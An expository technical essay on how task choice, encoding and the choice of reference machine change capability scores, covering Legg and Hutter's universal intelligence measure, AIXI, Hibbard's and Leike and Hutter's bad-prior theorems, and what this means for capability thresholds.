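# How encoding and task choice change measures of machine intelligence, and what this means for capability thresholds

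## What a capability score is made of

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI system performs over a range of tasks. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and some safety policies base duties on them. The score depends on both the system and the choices the tester makes before the test begins. How much those choices can change the score is an old problem in measuring intelligence, and for machines it can be stated precisely.

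Suppose two testers examine the same two systems on the same two kinds of task. System A solves 80% of the programming problems and 40% of the translation problems. System B solves 50% and 60%. The testers agree on all four figures. One of them cares mostly about programming and gives it three quarters of the weight, so A scores 70 and B scores 52.5. The other gives three quarters of the weight to translation, and now A scores 50 and B scores 57.5. Neither tester has made a mistake. A leads whenever programming carries more than 40% of the weight and B leads whenever it carries less, and nothing in the results settles which weight is right. (If one system were better at both subjects, the weights would not matter to the ranking. Every positive weighting would put that system ahead.)

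The weights are the most visible choice in a capability score, but its designers also choose which tasks to include and how to encode them, meaning how to write them as symbols. Psychologists faced the problem of task choice early. David Wechsler thought that the intelligence tests descended from Alfred Binet's 1905 test relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage, so he added non-verbal problems. For encoding, experiments on animals offer a rough analogue. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an estimate of what a rat can learn depends on which sense the experiment uses.

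Both examples come from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which also shows how much the scoring of a single task can matter. Suppose one player quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2 points, and then earns a full point in every round after that. After 100 rounds, the first player leads by 90 points to 36. The second draws level at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds. Which player counts as better therefore depends partly on how many rounds the tester includes.

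The last component is the aggregation rule, which turns results on many tasks into one score or ranking. Testers usually use a weighted average, but they could just as well judge each system by its weakest subject. Under that rule, B beats A by 50 to 40, and there are no weights to dispute.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, so they needed a way to describe tasks that assumed nothing about language, senses or bodies. They took one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. The agent is the system under test. The environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, where a reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given everything that has happened so far. Legg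 and Hutter define the agent by its policy alone, so its inner workings do not affect the measure.

Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2), keeping both coins if the guess is right and getting nothing if it is wrong. The player is the agent, the guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero. If the coins are fair, the policy "always guess 1" wins half the rounds and "always guess 2" wins a quarter. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess 2" wins 81% of the rounds and "always guess 1" wins 18%. A policy that counted the heads and changed its guess once the coins looked biased would do well in both versions.

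Comparing agents requires a single figure for each agent in each environment. Legg and Hutter use the expected total reward, which they call the agent's value in that environment, and they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game breaks this condition because a player can keep collecting dollars forever. It meets the condition if the prize shrinks, say to half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. With fair coins, "always guess 1" then has a value of 1/2 and "always guess 2" a value of 1/4. The condition means Legg and Hutter don't have to pick a separate discount rate for future rewards, but whoever writes the environment must instead decide how fast the prizes shrink.

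Nearly any game, exam or practical problem can be described this way. Legg and Hutter allow every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds. That makes the list of tasks infinite, so the tester cannot give every task the same weight, because an equal share of the total would be zero. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by the length of computer programs.

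### Measuring simplicity by program length

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any Turing machine. Given a coded description of that machine and its input, it produces the same output. It is in effect a programming language. Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that Python, C and Lisp can all compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can, and that there are infinitely many universal machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that choosing among them amounts to choosing an encoding for programs.

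Once someone has fixed a universal machine as the standard, it is the reference machine, and the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on it. In symbols, for a string x and a reference machine U,

K_U(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x.

A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A thousand digits picked at random almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them all.

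A shorter example is the string of digits 83014627595182640973. In an ordinary language, the natural program is a print command followed by the digits in quotation marks, which takes 28 characters. But Rathmanner and Hutter describe a language with one particular string built in as the value of the variable j. If that string is these twenty digits, the 7-character program "print j" will print them. The program's length therefore depends on the language as well as the digits. In fact, for any string there is some universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit.

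What keeps the notion from collapsing is the invariance theorem. It states that for two suitable reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on V. An interpreter for V that runs on U, followed by p, makes U print x. The shortest program for x on U is therefore at most as long as the interpreter and p combined. The same argument works in the other direction, and the constant is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the constant doesn't either. "Suitable" excludes some machines. Bédard gives the example of a universal machine that accepts programs only in unary notation, as long rows of 1s, so another machine's program cannot follow the interpreter unchanged. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found the theorem independently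 in the 1960s.

The choice of machine matters little for the measured complexity of long objects. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique. Rough arithmetic supports his view. Legg and Hutter put the best text compressors of their day at about 1.5 bits per character of English. At that rate, a novel of three million characters takes about 4.5 million bits, and a 500-bit difference between two machines changes that figure by about 0.01%.

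The theorem is of little use for short objects. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin built a working universal machine out of Lisp and proved that on it any n-bit string has a complexity of at most 2n + 140 bits. The 2n comes from a simple code that writes every bit twice and marks the end with an unequal pair, and the 140 comes from the routine that decodes it. In the book version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, essentially the same routine on another version of the machine gives a bound of 2n + 469. For the four-bit string 0101, the two bounds are 148 and 477 bits. These are upper bounds, not exact complexities, but they give an idea of the scale of the language's overhead, which accounts for nearly all of each figure.

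The ranking of short strings by complexity is as unreliable as their individual figures. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that if one string is simpler than another on some machine, another machine can always be built that reverses the order. They find the problem worst for strings shorter than the interpreter. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which develops a more restricted language to measure the complexity of short sequences, treats the dependence on the machine as "a fundamental problem" at that length. Rathmanner and Hutter are less concerned, regarding the extreme cases as a philosophical nuisance that only contrived machines produce, but they also accept that the choice of machine matters for short sequences.

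### The formula for universal intelligence

With these pieces in place, Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's value in μ, meaning its expected total reward there. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on the reference machine. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Universal intelligence is therefore between 0 and 1. Weightings of this sort, which give every computable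 environment some positive weight and usually give more to those with short programs, are called universal priors.

The weights on an infinite list of environments can only have a finite sum if they shrink towards zero. This does not determine which environments should get the most weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate this with the familiar test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to prefer the simpler rule. If intelligence includes that preference, a test should reward agents for it on average, and giving simple environments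 more weight does this.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of its description, regardless of how hard it is to do well there. To the objection that intelligence has more to do with coping with hard problems than with easy ones, they reply that complexity is different from difficulty. An enormously intricate environment is still trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Their formula also gives specialists low scores, as they intend. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. They conclude that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

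No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition that practical tests might approximate. A more awkward problem is that Υ depends on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem allows two machines to differ over K by a constant number of bits, but K sits in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30. The environments with the largest weights also have the shortest programs, for which the theorem's guarantee is weakest.

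Changing the length of each environment's description by two bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that A from the opening example scores 0.8 in a programming environment and 0.4 in a translation environment, while B scores 0.5 and 0.6. On one machine, the programming environment takes 3 bits to specify and the translation environment takes 5. On another machine, the lengths are reversed. Counting only these two environments, A leads on the first machine by about 0.113 to 0.081, and B leads on the second by about 0.091 to 0.075. The two testers from the opening example could therefore disagree about the ranking again, this time because they chose different programming languages to describe the environments.

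Legg and Hutter hoped that basing their measure on computation would free it from the biases of any one culture or species, but they conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They reported that their examples of simple agents kept roughly the same order under natural choices of machine, and they expected a switch between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They did not prove this, and later theorems show that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can badly distort the score. Legg and Hutter also suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, but admitted that nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

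### Benchmarks have the same form

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Its headline figure is usually the average result, and for n tasks that is

score(π) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is the system's result on task i and every weight wᵢ equals 1/n. This is the Legg-Hutter sum with a finite list. A question with a marked answer is a very short environment: the question is the observation, the answer is the action, and the mark is the reward. Legg and Hutter sketch their own practical test in just this way, as a large sample of simulated environments with a weight for each. The same decisions recur on both sides:

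| Choice | Universal intelligence | A typical benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks admitted | Every computable environment with total reward of at most 1 | A finite list that the benchmark's designers draw up |
| Encoding | The reference machine, and the symbols for actions and observations | The wording and layout of questions, and the form an answer must take |
| Weights | 2^(−K(μ)) | Equal for each question, or for each subject |
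| Scoring of each task | Expected total reward | Right or wrong, sometimes with partial credit |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted sum | Mean |

Giving every question equal weight isn't neutral, because each subject's weight then depends on how many questions the designers collected for it. A benchmark with 300 programming questions and 100 translation questions gives programming three quarters of the weight, whether or not anyone intended that. On the opening figures, A then scores 70 and B scores 52.5. If the designers average the two subject scores instead, the gap shrinks to 60 against 55. If each question counted equally but there were 300 on translation and 100 on programming, B would score higher than A.

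The formal measure has one advantage over benchmarks, because the invariance theorem limits how much its weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Any two suitable machines give an environment weights within a fixed factor of each other, though that factor may be large. Benchmarks have no such limit, since a task included in one and left out of another has zero weight in the second, and no constant factor can make up the difference.

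These choices matter in practice when a rule depends on the score. A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged capability at which a policy requires some action, such as further testing or a delay in release. If the threshold were 55 points, the policy would require action only for system A if the scores came from the tester who favours programming, and only for system B if they came from the tester who favours translation.

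## How the choice of reference machine changes a universal intelligence score

Because universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, a constant added to program length becomes a factor that multiplies an environment's weight. Suppose that any program for machine V also runs on machine U once a c-bit interpreter precedes it. Then for every environment μ,

K_U(μ) ≤ K_V(μ) + c, and so 2^(−K_U(μ)) ≥ 2^(−c) · 2^(−K_V(μ)).

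A move from V to U therefore leaves each environment with at least 2^(−c) of its old weight. Rewards are never negative, so the same bound carries over to the whole sum:

Υ_U(π) ≥ 2^(−c) · Υ_V(π).

For an agent that scores 0.8 on V, a 1-bit interpreter guarantees a score of at least 0.4 on U. A 10-bit interpreter guarantees about 0.0008, and a 100-bit interpreter about 6 × 10^(−31). The last guarantee adds practically nothing, since no score can fall below 0. A d-bit interpreter in the other direction limits the score on U to at most 2^d times the score on V, which is uninformative once that limit passes 1, the maximum possible score.

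The guarantee for rankings is weaker still. An agent that outscores another on V is certain to outscore it on U only if its score on V is more than 2^(c+d) times the other's. One very simple environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If it takes 10 bits to specify on V, every agent scores at least 1/1,024, so no agent can score more than 1,024 times as much as another. The theorem therefore guarantees no rankings when the lengths of the two interpreters add up to 10 bits or more.

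Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length, seldom worry about the choice of reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that this is because universal priors on two machines stay within constant factors of each other, and the field proves only theorems that hold on every machine. But a very small change to the machine can reverse the order in which Υ ranks two agents.

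Agent X earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. Agent Y earns 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 1 bit and B of 3 bits, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another, the complexities are swapped.

| Agent | A takes 1 bit, B takes 3 | A takes 3 bits, B takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/2 = 0.1625 |
| Y | 0.2/2 + 0.8/8 = 0.2 | 0.2/8 + 0.8/2 = 0.425 |

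If the agents do equally well everywhere else, X leads on the first machine and Y on the second. X's advantage in A equals Y's in B, so X leads whenever A has the shorter program, even by one bit.

A small change turns one of these machines into the other. Suppose that on the first machine the program 0 runs A and the program 100 runs B. Swapping what those two programs run, and leaving every other program alone, gives the second machine. No environment's complexity changes by more than 2 bits, so the invariance theorem holds between the two machines with a constant of 2. This guarantees only that Y's new score lies between 0.05 and 0.8, a range too wide to be useful.

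### Building the measure around one environment

Bill Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), took this to its extreme. Choose any environment μ and any small positive number ε. Hibbard's proposition states that on some universal machine, every agent π has a score in the range

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

In other words, the score is half the agent's result in a single environment, plus a remainder as small as the tester likes.

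The proof builds the machine. Take ε = 0.01 and find a whole number n for which 2^(−n) is below ε. Since 2^(−7) is about 0.0078, n = 7 will do. Then take an ordinary machine U₀ and define a new one that reads its programs like this:

- The program "1" runs μ.
- A program that starts with between one and seven 0s and then a 1 never halts.
- A program that starts with eight 0s runs whatever follows them, exactly as U₀ would.

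The new machine is universal, because every program for U₀ still works with eight 0s in front. The environment μ has a 1-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs a program eight bits longer than on U₀, which divides its weight by 256. The weights on U₀ added up to at most 1, so all the other environments together weigh at most 1/256.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table, but such a machine can reverse that ranking. Let μ be chess, and suppose Deep Blue earns 0.9 at it and the learner earns 0.05. On Hibbard's machine, with an eight-bit interpreter, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner scores less than 0.035, however many other environments the learner does well in.

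A milder concentration of weight is unavoidable on any machine because the weights have a finite sum. For any ε > 0, a finite number of environments determines all but ε of every agent's score. Hibbard concluded that a weaker agent that makes lucky choices early on, in simple and heavily weighted environments, can gain a lead that a stronger agent cannot make up in difficult environments with little weight.

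### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described the best possible agent for any given reference machine and named it AIXI. AIXI does not know at first which environment it is in, so it uses the universal prior as its initial probabilities, giving an environment of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of that observation and reward in that environment. It then considers every possible continuation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

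The connection with universal intelligence is easiest to see by averaging the environments themselves. The weighted average of all computable environments behaves like one large uncertain environment. The literature calls it a universal mixture and writes it as ξ. An agent's universal intelligence is simply its expected reward in that mixture:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ).

AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises V(π, ξ), so it also has the highest possible Υ. No program can compute AIXI's choices, but it remains the standard theoretical ceiling, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score.

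This argument uses a reference machine twice, to set AIXI's initial probabilities and to weight the test environments. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when the same machine does both. In an extended version of his paper, Hibbard (2008) sketched what can happen when the machines differ. He used a finite table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps to construct an environment that gives AIXI nothing at each of those steps and gives some other agent the full reward. If most of the reward falls within those n steps, a reference machine that gives this environment half the total weight can rank the other agent above AIXI.

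### Mixing in an extra environment

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turned such examples into general theorems. Its score has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, but it discounts future rewards instead of capping the total and admits a slightly wider class of environments. It also allows any universal prior that a program can approximate from below, not just 2^(−K). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) recounts a proof that, for sequence prediction, universal mixtures and the priors of universal machines are the same class, so choosing the weights in that setting is equivalent to choosing the machine.

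Most of their results rest on a short lemma. Take a universal mixture ξ, any environment ρ, a positive number q and a non-negative number q′, with q + q′ at most 1. Then

ξ′ = q·ξ + q′·ρ

is also a universal mixture. To see this, note that every environment keeps q times its old weight, which is still positive, while ρ receives an extra q′, and the total is still at most 1. Nothing else is required for a prior to count as universal. A tester can therefore put 99.9% of the weight on one favourite environment and spread the remaining 0.1% over all the others. In Hibbard's construction the favourite could never have more than half the weight, because the formula counts only the shortest program for each environment and that program has at least one bit. With general weights this limit disappears.

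Suppose ρ is an environment in which only the first action matters. One choice leads to a reward of 1 forever, which Leike and Hutter call heaven, and the other to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. If ρ has 99.9% of the weight, every deterministic agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 otherwise.

### Two priors that defeat AIXI

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior gives all agents the same score. For agents that live for m steps and have two possible actions, 0 and 1, they define a machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before it reaches the environment. Consider a one-step game that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. The mask 0 leaves the game unchanged, and the mask 1 makes it reward action 0 instead. The two programs are equally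 long, so they have equal weight and each action gets an average reward of 1/2. The masks cancel out differences between actions in the same way at every step of every environment, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The effect requires a machine built for a particular lifetime, and it ends if the agent lives longer than m steps.

The dogmatic prior does more damage and has no such limit on lifetime. Pick any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do, and then gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Now form the mixture

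ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment ν outweighs the ordinary mixture ξ by 100 to 1. Suppose that AIXI has followed π so far and that continuing to do so is worth more than 0.01 under ξ. If it deviates, it gets nothing more with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101. Deviating is therefore worth less than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following π. It never finds out that the threat was empty, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens while it obeys, and the odds between them stay at 100 to 1.

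A list of all computable environments has to include ones like ν, even though they may seem unfair. Legg and Hutter describe a similar trap, in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it, until the thirteenth note, when the stranger shoots the player for saying "Yes". Legg and Hutter use the game to show that the intelligent choice sometimes fails. They rely on such environments having little weight, but a dogmatic prior gives these environments most of the weight.

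With the right prior, AIXI can therefore imitate any computable policy so closely that their expected rewards differ by less than ε in every environment. In Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something when choosing among several. When predicting a sequence of bits, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) later reworked the proof to give each environment its own punishing counterpart and reached the same conclusion.

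### From bad priors to bad scores

Three corollaries apply these constructions to the Legg-Hutter score. The score's maximum is a little below 1 because some environments never give any reward, and its minimum is a little above 0 because others always give full reward. An agent needs as much skill to reach the minimum as to reach the maximum, since it must find the worst action every time.

In Corollary 13, the tester keeps an ordinary measure and changes AIXI's own prior. For any ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε of the minimum. It needs only a table of the worst agent's first k moves, because discounting makes everything after that negligible. A dogmatic prior built around this policy makes AIXI follow it. This AIXI still reasons perfectly by its own prior, yet its score on the ordinary measure is within ε of the lowest possible.

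In Corollary 14, AIXI stays fixed and the tester changes the measure. The tester finds AIXI's first action and gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Corollary 15 states that for any computable policy, including one that always does nothing, there is a universal prior under which that policy scores within ε of the maximum. The dogmatic construction that proves this may lower the maximum to the policy's level instead of raising the policy's score. But with the heaven-and-hell environment, if the do-nothing policy's first action leads to heaven, its absolute score is at least 1 − ε.

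Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine. Each reference machine still has a maximum score, but a different agent may reach it on each machine.

### No agent is better everywhere

If an agent such as AIXI did at least as well as its rivals in every environment, it would score at least as high as they do under any universal prior. A policy has a related property, Pareto optimality, if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to be an advantage that did not depend on the reference machine.

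Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, including the worst, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If a rival supposedly dominates a policy π, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. One can then construct an environment that replays this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate π. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" for π. It is computable even when π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It is also simple enough to stay in the class when complicated environments are excluded. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that act at random.

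Together with the mixing lemma, this implies that if two agents at some point act differently after the same history, while rewards still count, their ranking over all computable environments depends on the universal prior. Each agent has a buddy environment in which it beats the other, so the tester can give either one the higher score by putting enough weight on its buddy. Whether an agent crosses a threshold on Υ would also depend on the reference machine unless the policy fixed the machine.

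### Why prediction escapes the problem

Universal priors were invented for prediction, and they work well there on any suitable machine. Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, predicts a sequence one symbol at a time from a universal mixture of all computable ways of generating sequences. Let P_U(x) be the probability it gives to the sequence x on machine U, and let P_M(x) be the probability that some rival predictor M gives it. If U can run M by means of a program p of ℓ bits, then

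P_U(x) > 2^(−ℓ) · P_M(x), and so −log₂ P_U(x) < −log₂ P_M(x) + ℓ.

Young derives this bound in a few lines. A factor like 2^(−ℓ) makes the guarantee for Υ useless, but prediction error is a logarithm of probability, so here the factor becomes a fixed ℓ bits added to the total loss, however long the sequence is. If ℓ is 100, changing the machine adds at most 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

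Despite the bound, a poor reference machine can still harm prediction in the short run. Young notes that a sufficiently poor machine can make the limit on error arbitrarily large, though always finite. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that if a sequence's shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes. The theory guarantees only that the harm eventually stops. Universal intelligence has no comparable process, because the tester sets the weights before the test begins and no later evidence corrects them.

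AIXI updates its weights on the evidence it receives, but that evidence depends on its actions. Suppose it can choose between two slot machines, where the left one pays 0.3 in every round and the right one pays 0.9. Its prior is dogmatic about always choosing the left machine, with ε = 0.01, so it assigns a probability of 100/101 to an environment in which a single pull on the right ends all rewards. AIXI therefore never pulls the right lever, never observes the 0.9, and forgoes 0.6 in every round. A forecaster with the same prior who watches somebody else play can permanently rule out that environment the first time the right machine pays out. By then the bad prior has added log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, to the forecaster's total prediction loss, and it adds nothing after that.

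AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, even under a dogmatic prior. This is called on-policy convergence. But AIXI may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't take. Aslanides (2017) makes the same distinction in *AIXIjs*, noting that a passive learner with enough data overcomes any bias in a universal prior, while an agent that acts may not. Leike and Hutter note an exception that supports this explanation. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

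Rigged priors worsen a weakness that AIXI already has. Laurent Orseau proved that an agent of this type, with any prior over all computable environments, eventually stops exploring in some of them. As Leike explains, exploring means giving up reward now, and at some point the agent calculates that its current strategy is good enough and further experiments aren't worth the lost reward. If a better option later becomes available, the agent misses it, and in Orseau's construction it falls short of the best achievable value by 1/2 from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) both repeat that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its prior is bad.

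The known remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be worthwhile. An algorithm called BayesExp adds bursts of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn enough from them. Another, Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one for a while before picking again. Leike shows that both come to act optimally in the long run whatever universal prior they start from, given some conditions on how they discount the future. But such an agent must also try actions that might ruin it. If the environment contains traps, it will eventually fall into one, and then it counts as optimal only because no action available inside the trap would do better. These algorithms also only stop the agent's long-run performance from depending on its own prior, so a tester comparing two of them by Υ still has to choose the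 weights.

### How contrived the bad machines are

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Veness made it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they accepted that problematic reference machines exist but expected a fairly simple and natural one to give sensible results. One way to test the reply is to measure how far each bad machine is from an ordinary one. If the interpreters between them had to be enormous, a simple limit on interpreter length would exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their two priors, and Leike's thesis added a third:

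| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary machine U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, m is the agent's lifetime in steps, and PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

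The reply works against the indifference prior. For an agent that lives for a million steps, the bound in the right-hand column is a million bits, and a reasonable limit on interpreter length would exclude that machine. The reply fails against the dogmatic prior, where the right-hand figure is only 7 bits with ε = 0.01 and 20 bits with ε at one in a million. Kolmogorov expected even reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, and a limit loose enough to admit those would also admit a machine with a figure of 7. The left-hand figure is mostly the length of the description of U, which is the same however foolish the enforced policy is. The rest grows with the policy's complexity, but a policy like "always do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. Hibbard's machine also needs only 8 bits to run ordinary programs, though in the other direction its interpreter has to contain a description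 of the favoured environment.

The Gödel prior shows that the choice of reference machine can matter even when translating between two machines takes a program of length zero. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, runs only programs whose claims about future reward it can formally prove. Leike modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and would misbehave if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the modified machine gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed, so AIXItl can no longer prove anything about what the machine will do and has no approved programs to run. This prior disables the agent without changing the measure, since machines with the same outputs also assign the same weights.

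Leike and Hutter point out a more basic problem with limiting interpreter length. The limit has to refer to some trusted machine, so someone still has to choose a machine. They agree that their bad machines are unnatural and hope that the constructions will guide the search for a natural one, although the best-known attempt to find one failed. Ignoring program length and giving all environments equal weight doesn't help either, because under certain conditions every agent then gets the same score. This result is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem.

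These theorems show that the definition of Υ allows two ordinary programming languages to rank two real agents differently, but not that any two languages would. If one agent is better than the other in nearly all the simple environments, most ordinary languages will probably agree on the order, as Legg and Hutter expected. If the agents have different strengths, as X and Y do, the languages don't have to be contrived to disagree. It is enough that one describes A more briefly and the other describes B more briefly. The experimental evidence was thin when Legg and Veness defended the measure in 2011. They had tried one reference machine, with a range of minor modifications that left the results qualitatively unchanged, and they took some comfort from the fact that it was the first they had tried.

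## Attempts to find a weighting of environments that is not arbitrary

The choice of a reference machine is arbitrary unless there is a reason for it that every tester would accept. Researchers have looked for such a reason in averages over all machines, symmetry, the theory of elections and physics, and some have concluded that there isn't one.

### Equal weights

One way to avoid favouring any environment is to weight them all equally. This is impossible with infinitely many environments, so Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, adapted the Legg-Hutter measure to environments with a limited number of states. Each environment is a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every combination of state and action, and all tables with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard proved that if environments never return to an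 earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the best learner and an agent that always does nothing both score 0.5.

The condition matters because it leaves an agent nothing to learn. Suppose a test has two rounds, and in each round the agent chooses left or right and receives a reward of 0 or 1. If the environment has only one state, there are four possible reward tables, one for each way of assigning rewards to left and right. An agent that starts with left, repeats it after a reward and otherwise switches will earn a reward in the second round on three of the four tables. An agent that always chooses left will earn one on only two. If the second round instead takes place in a new state, with its own rewards for left and right, the first round carries no information about the second, and every agent earns a second-round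 reward on exactly half of the possible tables.

Hibbard proved the general case by grouping together, for any given state and action, the tables that differ only in the reward for that pair. Because the state cannot have occurred before, the agent arrives there with the same history in every table of the group and is equally likely to take the action. Each possible reward therefore occurs equally often. Hibbard considered it realistic to assume that no state recurs, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never returns to exactly the same state. He concluded that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future.

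*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) takes a similar view of classification, the task of labelling objects after seeing some labelled examples. If every possible labelling is equally likely, every algorithm mislabels the same share of the unseen objects on average: half of them if there are two labels, and nine tenths if there are ten. Under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Almost all labellings have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so a test that weights all labellings equally is mostly a test of guessing random labels.

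Lattimore and Hutter replaced the equal weights with Solomonoff's prior, which favours labellings with short programs, and proved that some algorithm then does better than guessing. Their proof relies on the labelling that gives every object the label 1. Its weight never falls below a fixed minimum however many objects there are, so an algorithm gains by expecting an unbroken run of 1s to continue. They call the result "extremely weak" because the gain may be tiny. They also point out that some unequal weightings with the right symmetries still leave all algorithms tied.

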